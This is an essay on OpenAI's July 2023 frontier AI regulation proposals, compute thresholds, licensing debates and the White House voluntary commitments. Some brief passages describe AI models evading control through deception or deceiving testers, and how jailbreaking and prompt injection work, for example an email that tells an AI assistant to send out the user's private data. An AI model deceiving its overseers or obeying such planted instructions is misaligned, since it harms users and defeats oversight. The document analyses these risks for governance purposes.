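# OpenAI's July 2023 proposals for regulating frontier AI, and the White House voluntary commitments

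## Why OpenAI and its co-authors called for regulation in July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published two documents on governing the most capable AI models. OpenAI employees wrote the first, a research paper dated 6 July and titled "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", with academics, think-tank researchers and staff of rival companies. They asked governments to create safety standards, require reports from developers and enforce the rules, possibly through licences. The second, a post dated 21 July and titled "Moving AI governance forward", listed eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them.

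*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but said it "is unlikely to provide sufficient protection". Two weeks later, OpenAI announced a set of promises that amounted to self-regulation. These commitments fit the plan OpenAI's leaders had sketched in May, but only if law followed: companies would adopt some rules voluntarily, and countries would then make them binding.

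### What OpenAI asked for in May 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, and Altman proposed three, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). First, a new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Second, a model would have to pass tests before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself onto outside computers. Third, independent experts would audit the results.

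Altman's written statement was milder. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. Registration is a much lighter burden than licensing, because a company only has to inform the government, not get its permission. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he said he meant it not for what models could do that day but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI was therefore asking for licences on its future products, and GPT-4, its best model at the time, would not have needed one.

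Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed with the whole approach. She argued that the law should govern particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and that existing regulators could handle most of the oversight. Much of the July paper reads as a reply to that position, though it does not name her.

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect, audit and restrict any project above a set level of capability or computing resources. They wanted companies and open-source projects below that level to work without licences or audits. They thanked Jade Leung and Miles Brundage of OpenAI for their help, who both became co-authors of the July paper.

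### Who wrote the paper

The paper has 24 authors. Its two corresponding authors worked outside the AI companies. Markus Anderljung was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the economist Anton Korinek was at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. But two of the three people credited in the authorship note with a leading part in the writing and research, Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were OpenAI staff. Other authors worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere's research arm, several universities and a law firm.

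According to a further note, the listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper, and neither do their employers. OpenAI repeated this disclaimer on its page for the paper. OpenAI staff helped to lead the proposal and the company chose to publicise it, but that does not make every line company policy. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager conceded that readers might suspect authors from AI companies of tilting the text towards their employers' interests, and called this suspicion "healthy".

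### What counts as a frontier AI model

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers it has learned. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, such as a large share of the text on the internet, and people can then adapt it to many different tasks.

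Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They give four examples of such capabilities:

- letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon;
- producing persuasive disinformation, tailored to each reader, with hardly any instruction from the user;
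- attacking computer systems with unprecedented skill;
- evading human control through deception.

They did not think that any model on the market in mid-2023 had reached this level.

The word "could" matters in the definition because most of the precautions the authors want, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, come before anyone knows whether a model has them. A rule that applied only to models with a proven dangerous capability would never cover a developer who didn't test. But "could" also makes the definition vague, since someone has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply. The authors admit that this may be hard and that their wording is too imprecise for a statute.

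They exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They exclude such systems because the maker intends the harm, or at least foresees it, so more targeted laws can address it and courts can more easily hold the maker liable. The developer of a foundation model may not know the dangerous capability exists.

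Some authors preferred to define frontier development instead as any development aimed at novel and broad capabilities. A regulator could apply this definition by covering every model trained with more compute than those already on the market, without first assessing whether it was dangerous. But this rule would be less closely tied to its purpose, because it would cover a large, harmless model and miss a dangerous one trained with slightly less compute than the largest model on the market.

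### The 10^26 FLOP threshold

In an appendix, the authors look for something a regulator could measure in advance. The simplest option they suggest is a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though they offer the number as an example and say they have no definite recommendation. In 2023, this was possibly more compute than anyone had used for a single model, and the authors estimate that the compute alone would cost around $100 million or more.

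A standard approximation shows what the number means. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights (also called parameters) times the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The factor of six arises because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of text:

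6 × (1 × 10^12) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The method is attractive because a developer knows both quantities before training starts. The threshold is simple and objective, and only a rich company can cross it, so the burden falls on firms that can afford lawyers and testers. The authors also suggest exempting all models below the threshold, so that academics and small companies would know they are not covered.

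The drawback of a fixed compute threshold, as the authors acknowledge, is that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of about 35 (2^(41/8)) over the 41 months from July 2023 to December 2026. A model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP when the paper came out would then need about 3 × 10^24 today, and a fixed threshold would miss it by a wide margin.

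*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) traces the 8-month figure to a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Newer estimates are mostly faster. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Over the same 41 months, these rates give very different results.

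| Assumed yearly reduction in compute needed | Reduction after 41 months | Compute now needed for a 10^26 FLOP model of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (Epoch AI's low end) | about 11× | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.8× (halving every 8 months) | about 35× | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | about 2,600× | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 50× (Epoch AI's high end) | about 640,000× | 2 × 10^20 FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe. It would mean that a training run about two thousand times smaller than GPT-3's in 2020 could produce a model at the 2023 threshold. The rate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is also hard to believe, at least when extended over several years, and averaging the same data another way gives about 16×. Epoch AI calls its own evidence shoddy because few companies disclose their training compute and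 benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to support a long trend.

The threshold may also lose its effectiveness more slowly than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. If that is right, someone working far below the threshold gains less than a large laboratory does. The finding is suggestive at best, because the researchers extrapolated from small-scale experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

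The compute used in the biggest training runs has since grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rough estimate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this year's frontier runs near 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The leading models now exceed a threshold that was once above nearly every model, as the authors wanted, but the unregulated models below it are far more capable than they were in 2023. Compute also doesn't always rise from one generation to the next. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

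Anderljung and colleagues proposed lowering the compute threshold by formula as newer models improve on standard benchmarks, much as the law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also suggested light requirements on releasing models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold, because one developer could release the weights of a model just under it and someone else could train the model further, taking the total over. Neither measure helps if training costs fall far enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a point at which a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute no longer work. Anderljung and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2023, writing that if millions of people could build frontier models, regulators might do better to police how people use the models and to strengthen society's defences.

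### Unexpected capabilities

The case for regulating models themselves, and not just their uses as Montgomery proposed, rests on three problems. The first is that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them. A criminal may discover such a capability before the developer does, and a regulator who monitors hospitals and power stations will not catch it.

Anderljung and colleagues note that a model's average error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute and data, but particular skills do not always improve this way. In several language models, abilities such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi stayed near zero over a range of model sizes and then improved abruptly. Nobody can test for every task in advance, and capabilities also grow after release. Users found that telling a model to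 reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to a search engine.

Critics already disputed that abilities really emerge suddenly, calling the effect a "mirage" produced by the choice of measure. Suppose, for example, that a model must produce a ten-digit answer, and that its accuracy on each digit rises steadily with size, from 50% to 90% to 99%. The chance of getting all ten digits right goes from 0.1% to 35% to 90%. On a test that accepts only perfect answers, the skill seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each digit improved gradually.

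The authors gave two replies in an appendix. The first is that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often the ones that matter. The second is that even where some smooth measure would have predicted the jump, people may not know beforehand which one to use. When two models get a mathematics problem wrong, for example, it is unclear whether the better one is the model whose answer is closer to the correct number or the model that made only one mistake in its method. The second reply is stronger, because the critics explain a jump after it has happened, while a regulator needs a forecast. Still, the critics' argument gives some hope that forecasting is possible, and the authors asked for more research on it.

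Evidence since then is consistent with general ability being fairly predictable and individual skills being less so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a regular trend in which the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. Yet when Epoch AI scored the leading models in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). An overall score is a poor guide to any one ability, and the dangerous capabilities on the authors' list are all specific abilities.

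### Deployment safety

The second problem is that a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in general use, or even guarantee that it behaves as intended with well-meaning users. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. In a related attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of an email that looks harmless to its human recipient but contains text telling an AI email assistant to send out the user's private data.

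Altman had told the Senate that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for disallowed content. That rate is good for ordinary use, but it offers little assurance against a determined attacker, who can try hundreds of variations and needs only one to work. Undiscovered capabilities make this worse, because a company cannot build safeguards against them.

Refusal training cannot remove the difficulty that the same output can be useful or harmful depending on who asked for it. For example, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in October 2026 on a test of GLM 5.3, a model from the company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Programmers often publish the repair for a security flaw before the update reaches users. Given such repairs for the Firefox browser, GLM 5.3 worked backwards to the flaws and wrote working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders need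 the same skill to judge which flaws are urgent. Since people can run GLM 5.3 on their own machines, no company can watch for misuse or cut off an abuser.

### Proliferation

That leads to the third problem, which is that dangerous capabilities can spread. Creating a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs very little by comparison, so far more people can misuse a dangerous model than can build it. Anderljung and colleagues describe three ways a capability spreads: the developer releases the weights, a competitor reproduces the result, or a thief steals it. In their examples, the speed of spread varies widely.

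In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied. Within about a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then spent under $600 to train a LLaMA model further on sample answers from an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, imitated ChatGPT and appeared about three months after it. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and an outside group published an equally capable open version, OpenFold, two years later. OpenAI and its co-authors add that these cases are not necessarily typical and that some did no harm or were beneficial.

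They called open release "an important public good" because it lowers costs and lets outsiders study the models, but they worried that it cannot be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model when it learns of a danger. It can do neither once other people have copies. Security researchers keep quiet about a flaw until the affected company has had time to fix it, and they thought developers should likewise hold back the weights of a frontier model until they can show that deployment is safe.

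The authors estimated in 2023 that competitors commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one to two years. The delay now looks shorter, and the models that catch up often have public weights. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

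These figures probably understate the open models' lag somewhat. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The lag is also longer in cybersecurity, one of the areas that worried the authors most. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. A regulator who kept a closed model off the market because it could be used to attack computer systems would still have well under a year before people could download something similar, unless the rule also applied to whoever released the weights.

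## Standards, reporting and licences: what the paper proposed and how critics answered

Anderljung and colleagues concluded from these three problems that rules have to apply while a developer is building a model as well as after its release. They proposed three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. They wrote mainly with the United States in mind.

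### Standards and visibility

Developers would first try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups. The practices that worked could become national and international standards, which governments could later write into law. European product safety has worked in a similar way since the 1980s. The law sets an aim, such as a "sufficiently robust" product, and technical standards spell out what that means. For frontier models the process had hardly begun in 2023, because nobody had a dependable set of tests for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* called on governments to speed it up by funding research, giving academics computing time and requiring that the AI systems they buy be tested.

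Regulators also need to know what companies are building. Companies could disclose this voluntarily, or the law could require regular reports, as US law has required of listed companies since 1934. Auditors could check developers against an agreed standard, and the law could protect employees who report dangers. Because the information could attract thieves, "Frontier AI Regulation" advised regulators to collect only what they need and show it to few people. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where co-author Jess Whittlestone worked, put this kind of visibility first among the steps governments could take immediately.

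### From voluntary certificates to licences

The mildest way to secure compliance is voluntary certification against a shared standard. The authors expected certification to build useful habits but thought it would not be enough for frontier models. Some of them later wrote in Lawfare that turmoil on OpenAI's board had shown the shortcomings of self-regulation.

A stricter option is a supervisory authority, a public body that can demand documents, inspect premises and order audits. It could publish the names of companies that break the rules, fine them and, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. As an example of a bad case, the paper describes a company that repeatedly releases models that greatly help cybercriminals, ignores the regulator's instructions and so causes billions of dollars of damage.

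These penalties come after the offence. Under a licensing system, by contrast, the activity is illegal until the government permits it. "Frontier AI Regulation" distinguishes two kinds of licence.

A deployment licence is permission to release a model widely. The developer would get and keep it by showing that the model meets the safety standards. The paper compares this to medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing.

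A development licence is permission to build a model. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for licensing models this early. Thieves can steal a model, or an employee can leak it, before release. Companies also use new models internally and try them out on paid testers, so a model may affect the world well before its official launch. Some models may never go on sale because the developer wants them for something else, such as inventing products to sell. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. The paper suggests subsidies to help smaller organisations with the cost.

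"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that requiring permission before deployment is less common but offers two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing and must fly under restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The pathogen program is the closer match because the main worry there is also that something dangerous will escape.

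"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" listed licensing as one option rather than calling for it immediately. It considered licences suitable only for the highest-risk activities, and only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. For the models of 2023, it said, licensing could be an excessive burden. In their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung and colleagues left open whether licensing was yet warranted or feasible. Altman had gone further, asking the Senate outright for a licensing agency.

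*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined the comparison with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves, and found a poor fit in several places: it is hard to say what the regulated product is, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and the risks may spread from one place to another. The harm from a bad drug, by contrast, falls mostly on the people who take it.

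Slow review is another difficulty. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a study by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, cites a median FDA review time of 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018. That is more than twice this year's average lag between closed and open-weight models, so the public might be able to download an equally capable model before a review that long had ended.

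### The four safety standards

Developers need to know what they have to do, however the rules are enforced. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four minimum standards for frontier models, which they thought would also suit other foundation models.

**Risk assessment.** The developer would test for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately afterwards. It would also test controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. The paper predicted that controllability would be harder to measure, especially if a model could deceive its testers. A capability would count as dangerous only if it added significantly to what people could do without the model. For example, a model that repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find adds little risk.

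Independent experts check the developer's work through audits and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully). They need enough time, money and access to test the model as users would encounter it, because a shallow check creates false confidence. They should publish their results or send them to a regulator.

**Deployment according to risk.** The assessment determines whether and how the developer may release the model. "Frontier AI Regulation" sketches four levels, each with an example from biology.

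| Assessed risk | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, for perhaps 12 months |
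| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them | Identity checks on users, limits on further training, banned uses and strict monitoring |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design pathogens able to cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID and order their manufacture by itself | No release; guard against theft and consider deleting the model |

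The second level would in effect forbid open release until the monitoring period ended, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives them to everybody, including high-risk parties. The line between the third and fourth levels is hard to draw. The vaccine assistant may go on sale only if its safeguards work, yet *Frontier AI Regulation* stresses that users keep getting round safeguards. It calls for "sufficiently high confidence" that the safeguards will hold, without specifying how much is sufficient.

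After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. It would adjust the restrictions if the risk had changed. The developer would also have to be able to withdraw the model quickly, which is another reason not to release the weights.

These ideas had broad support among specialists. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before release, and the same share supported outside audits and red-teaming.

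"Frontier AI Regulation" predicted that frontier models would later face stricter standards, such as a limit on how far each model may go beyond the last one known to be safe. Suppose the largest safe model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the limit was a factor of five. The next model could then use up to 10^26 FLOP, or half that if algorithms had become twice as efficient in the meantime.

### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

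Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote the fullest early reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). It appeared on 10 July, four days after the paper. The essay began as a review that the authors had agreed to. Leung and Anderljung gave him early drafts of the paper, and another co-author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen the criticism.

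Howard compares a foundation model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. Because a model does nothing until someone uses it, he argues that developing one cannot be harmful. He would make people liable for what they do with AI and regulate high-risk uses such as medicine. Anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks in advance.

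Guha and colleagues add a practical reason to prefer rules on use. Safety tests work best when they imitate real conditions, as crash tests imitate common road accidents. The developer of a foundation model does not know what people will use it for, so a regulator can't easily decide what the test should be.

*Frontier AI Regulation* again answers that rules on use miss criminals. The paper has the stronger case on theft. Howard himself stresses that model weights are easy to copy and that people will use bribery and blackmail to get them. If he is right, security rules have to start before release. The paper's case for testing is weaker. A list of dangerous capabilities tells testers what to look for, which partly meets the crash-test objection, but it can't include capabilities nobody has thought of.

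Guha and colleagues also doubt that language models were the right target for preventing biological weapons. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named possible pathogens and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information by browsing Wikipedia. They suggest tighter control of laboratories and raw materials instead. Anderljung and colleagues partly agree. They too would discount information that is already available, and they want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. The Wikipedia comparison is good evidence about the chatbots of 2023, which Anderljung and colleagues did not consider severely dangerous either, but it is weak evidence about later models.

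In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed a way around the dispute: write the law to cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. The 2023 paper had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, noting that a licence could attach either to an activity or to the organisation carrying it out.

### Could a government enforce a licence?

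A month before the paper appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued against licensing in general. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that malicious developers would not apply for licences, so governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training came to require less compute, governments would have to monitor ever smaller runs. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44.

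Their other example was Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models. Its makers trained it on 384 graphics chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices quoted in the essay, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, the training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million because large customers pay less. Thousands of organisations could afford either amount. They concluded that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most.

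Howard reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. The chips that train AI models are the same ones that run computer games, and volunteers could pool them over the internet, so he thought effective control would require surveillance of everybody's computers. He overstated the problem for the largest models, which need far more computing power and coordination than Falcon did, but the problem becomes more serious as costs fall.

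Anderljung and colleagues largely accept the long-run point, as their remarks on falling training costs show, but they do not discuss how useful a delay of a few years would be. It could be very useful if governments spent the time preparing, for instance by screening DNA orders, and of little use otherwise.

*Frontier AI Regulation* has a better answer to the worry that developers would move abroad. If the rules cover every model that people in a country can use, a company that moves must still follow them or give up its customers there. This works for companies that want to sell in large markets, but it does nothing to stop a foreign group from putting its weights online for free.

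Even willing companies would be hard to supervise. Developers update their models often, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to need a new licence. The FDA has explored approving a plan for limited future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, but a general-purpose model can change in many more ways. Staffing is also a problem. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a shorter version of the study by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, noted that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. *Frontier AI Regulation* called expertise crucial and urged governments to invest in it. It praised a US scheme that places technologists in Congress, but acknowledged that the scheme was unlikely to be enough.

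American law adds complications that none of these critics discussed at length. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of licensing and research controls, finds that free-speech protections may cover some algorithms and outputs but do not rule out regulation. The government would also have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because after that point it could not take the interest away without a fair procedure.

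The basic objection persists in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), where Koonin considers regulating AI's uses broadly feasible within a country but finds traditional regulation much less effective against development at the global frontier.

### Who would gain power?

Howard mainly fears that the proposed rules would concentrate power. He argues that the public would get a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while a few companies kept the full models. If AI became extremely powerful, the people inside those companies would have an advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to control them. Others would then steal the models or spend the roughly $100 million needed to train their own. He would prefer open models, so that far more people could look for dangers and build defences. He concedes that if AI stops well short of such power, the proposals would at worst be unnecessary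 and lead to some regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry. His objection is therefore strongest if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is also the scenario that worried the authors.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expected licensing to concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications relied on one model, a single security flaw would expose them all, and a job applicant rejected by one hiring system might be rejected by every other. Their prediction of concentration is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could enforce a licence, since an unenforceable rule would not keep competitors out. Both could be partly true if law-abiding small companies obeyed the rule and criminals ignored it, in which case licensing would reduce competition without stopping misuse.

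Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could centralise power. They suggest action against abuses of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk AI systems. These measures do not answer Howard, because his complaint is about who controls the most powerful systems, and access to low-risk ones would not narrow the gap he describes.

Their reply on innovation is more convincing. They argue that the rules would spare smaller companies most of the burden and let them build products on models that someone had already checked. They hold this view only "tentatively", and the rules would help companies that use frontier models more than companies that want to build them. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion.

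*Frontier AI Regulation* proposes familiar remedies for regulatory capture: independent experts, a wide range of interest groups, and waiting periods before officials may work for companies they used to regulate. These might help, but critics suspected that capture had already begun. Kapoor and Narayanan said that the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as capture. Guha and colleagues observed that companies calling for licences might benefit from them, and reported that the number of organisations lobbying on AI in the US rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022.

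*Frontier AI Regulation* says least about abuse by governments. It recognises that corrupt or authoritarian leaders could misuse the power to block a model, then lists questions about checks and balances without answering them. Some observers of US policy no longer consider this danger hypothetical. *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 essay, argues that an officially voluntary federal testing programme became compulsory approval in practice.

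Some critics of licensing favoured lighter measures that overlap with the paper's second building block. Guha and colleagues recommended incident reporting, government oversight of independent auditors, and stronger powers for existing agencies instead of a new agency. They also thought a light register of models could be useful.

Gillian Hadfield, one of the paper's 24 authors, proposed such a register in the same month, with Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on the Stanford study. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that developers would tell the government, in confidence, about a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and the government could suspend the registration if it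 discovered a serious danger. That power makes the register resemble a licence, but a developer could go ahead without permission unless the government objected.

### Critics who wanted stronger rules

Some people who feared that AI could kill everyone thought the proposals were far too weak. They considered fines and public criticism inadequate if a single violation could be catastrophic, and they wanted officials to oversee training runs and stop those that broke the rules. In their view, the paper's example of a company repeatedly ignoring its regulator described a failure that must never happen.

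Anderljung agreed with much of this. He thought the world would need something like licences or advance approval for releases, and ideally for decisions to train especially risky models. Companies that rent out computing power might have to check that customers buying more than a certain amount held a licence. That would partly answer Kapoor and Narayanan on enforcement, but it is not in the paper. Justin Bullock, another co-author, accepted that the proposals were unambitious and said the aim had been to find steps a diverse group could agree on. He doubted that any system could guarantee perfect compliance.

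Anderljung thought a broad coalition was worth weaker recommendations. The paper's recommendations are therefore the ones that 24 people from rival companies, universities and think tanks were willing to publish together, and some of them privately wanted stronger ones. He also thought loud calls from industry for burdensome rules could be counterproductive, because people might suspect the industry's motives. Altman had made such a call in the Senate seven weeks before the paper came out.

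## The White House commitments of 21 July 2023 and how well they were kept

On 21 July 2023, two weeks after the paper came out, President Biden met the leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. He announced that the seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments about how they would build and release their next models, which were much milder than a licence requirement.

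Most of OpenAI's post that day is the White House's text. In a short introduction, OpenAI added that it would keep testing governance practices for highly capable foundation models and invest in research that could inform regulation, such as ways to assess dangerous capabilities. Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, said in the post that the commitments would add "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws, but she did not repeat Altman's call for a licensing agency.

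### The eight commitments

The White House grouped the promises under safety, security and trust.

**Safety.** Companies promised to red-team every major new model the commitments cover, using their own staff and independent experts. The testers were to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of letting models use tools or control physical equipment; models' ability to copy themselves; and societal harms such as discrimination.

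The text sets no minimum amount of testing and doesn't link the results to the decision to release. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes this and the related problem that outside experts might test an early version that the company then changes. Read literally, the commitments allow a company to release a model even after discovering that it helps people make weapons. Under the standards in the July paper, that discovery would have restricted or stopped the release.

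The second promise is to work towards sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company would set up or join a forum for this. Five days after the commitments were announced, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's backing might ease worries that antitrust law would stop competitors from cooperating on safety. But the text says only that a forum "can" help companies exchange warnings, so a company could argue that joining one is enough to keep the promise.

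**Security.** Companies promised to guard the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property. They would limit access to staff who need the weights for their jobs, store the weights securely, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak them. Companies had good reason to do this anyway. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in its researchers' collected comments, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that frontier models have huge commercial value.

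The fourth promise is to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. A company can offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security flaws. The text gives unsafe behaviour as an example of a weakness but does not list what a programme must cover.

None of the eight commitments restricts companies from publishing their model weights. The White House came closest in its fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), where it wrote that companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called that line "a gaping hole". Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Meta signed the commitments but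 could keep publishing weights, despite the July paper's warnings about open release.

**Trust.** The fifth promise is to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images. It doesn't cover text, or sound and images that people can easily tell aren't real. Caleb Withers of CNAS called the omission of text a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems mainly produced text, but he added that paraphrasing can defeat a text watermark.

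Sixth, companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, though each company has to judge for itself which releases are "significant". The report should cover the model's capabilities and limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of safety evaluations and adversarial testing. A company may withhold details about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

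The last two promises are the vaguest, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking most of their terms. In the first, the companies promised to prioritise research on societal risks and committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, protecting children, and advancing privacy and safety research. In the second, they agreed to support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

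### Which models the promises cover, and for how long

Promises that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This excluded GPT-4 and any later model weaker than it, so on the day of the announcement the promises to red-team and report covered no model that the public could use.

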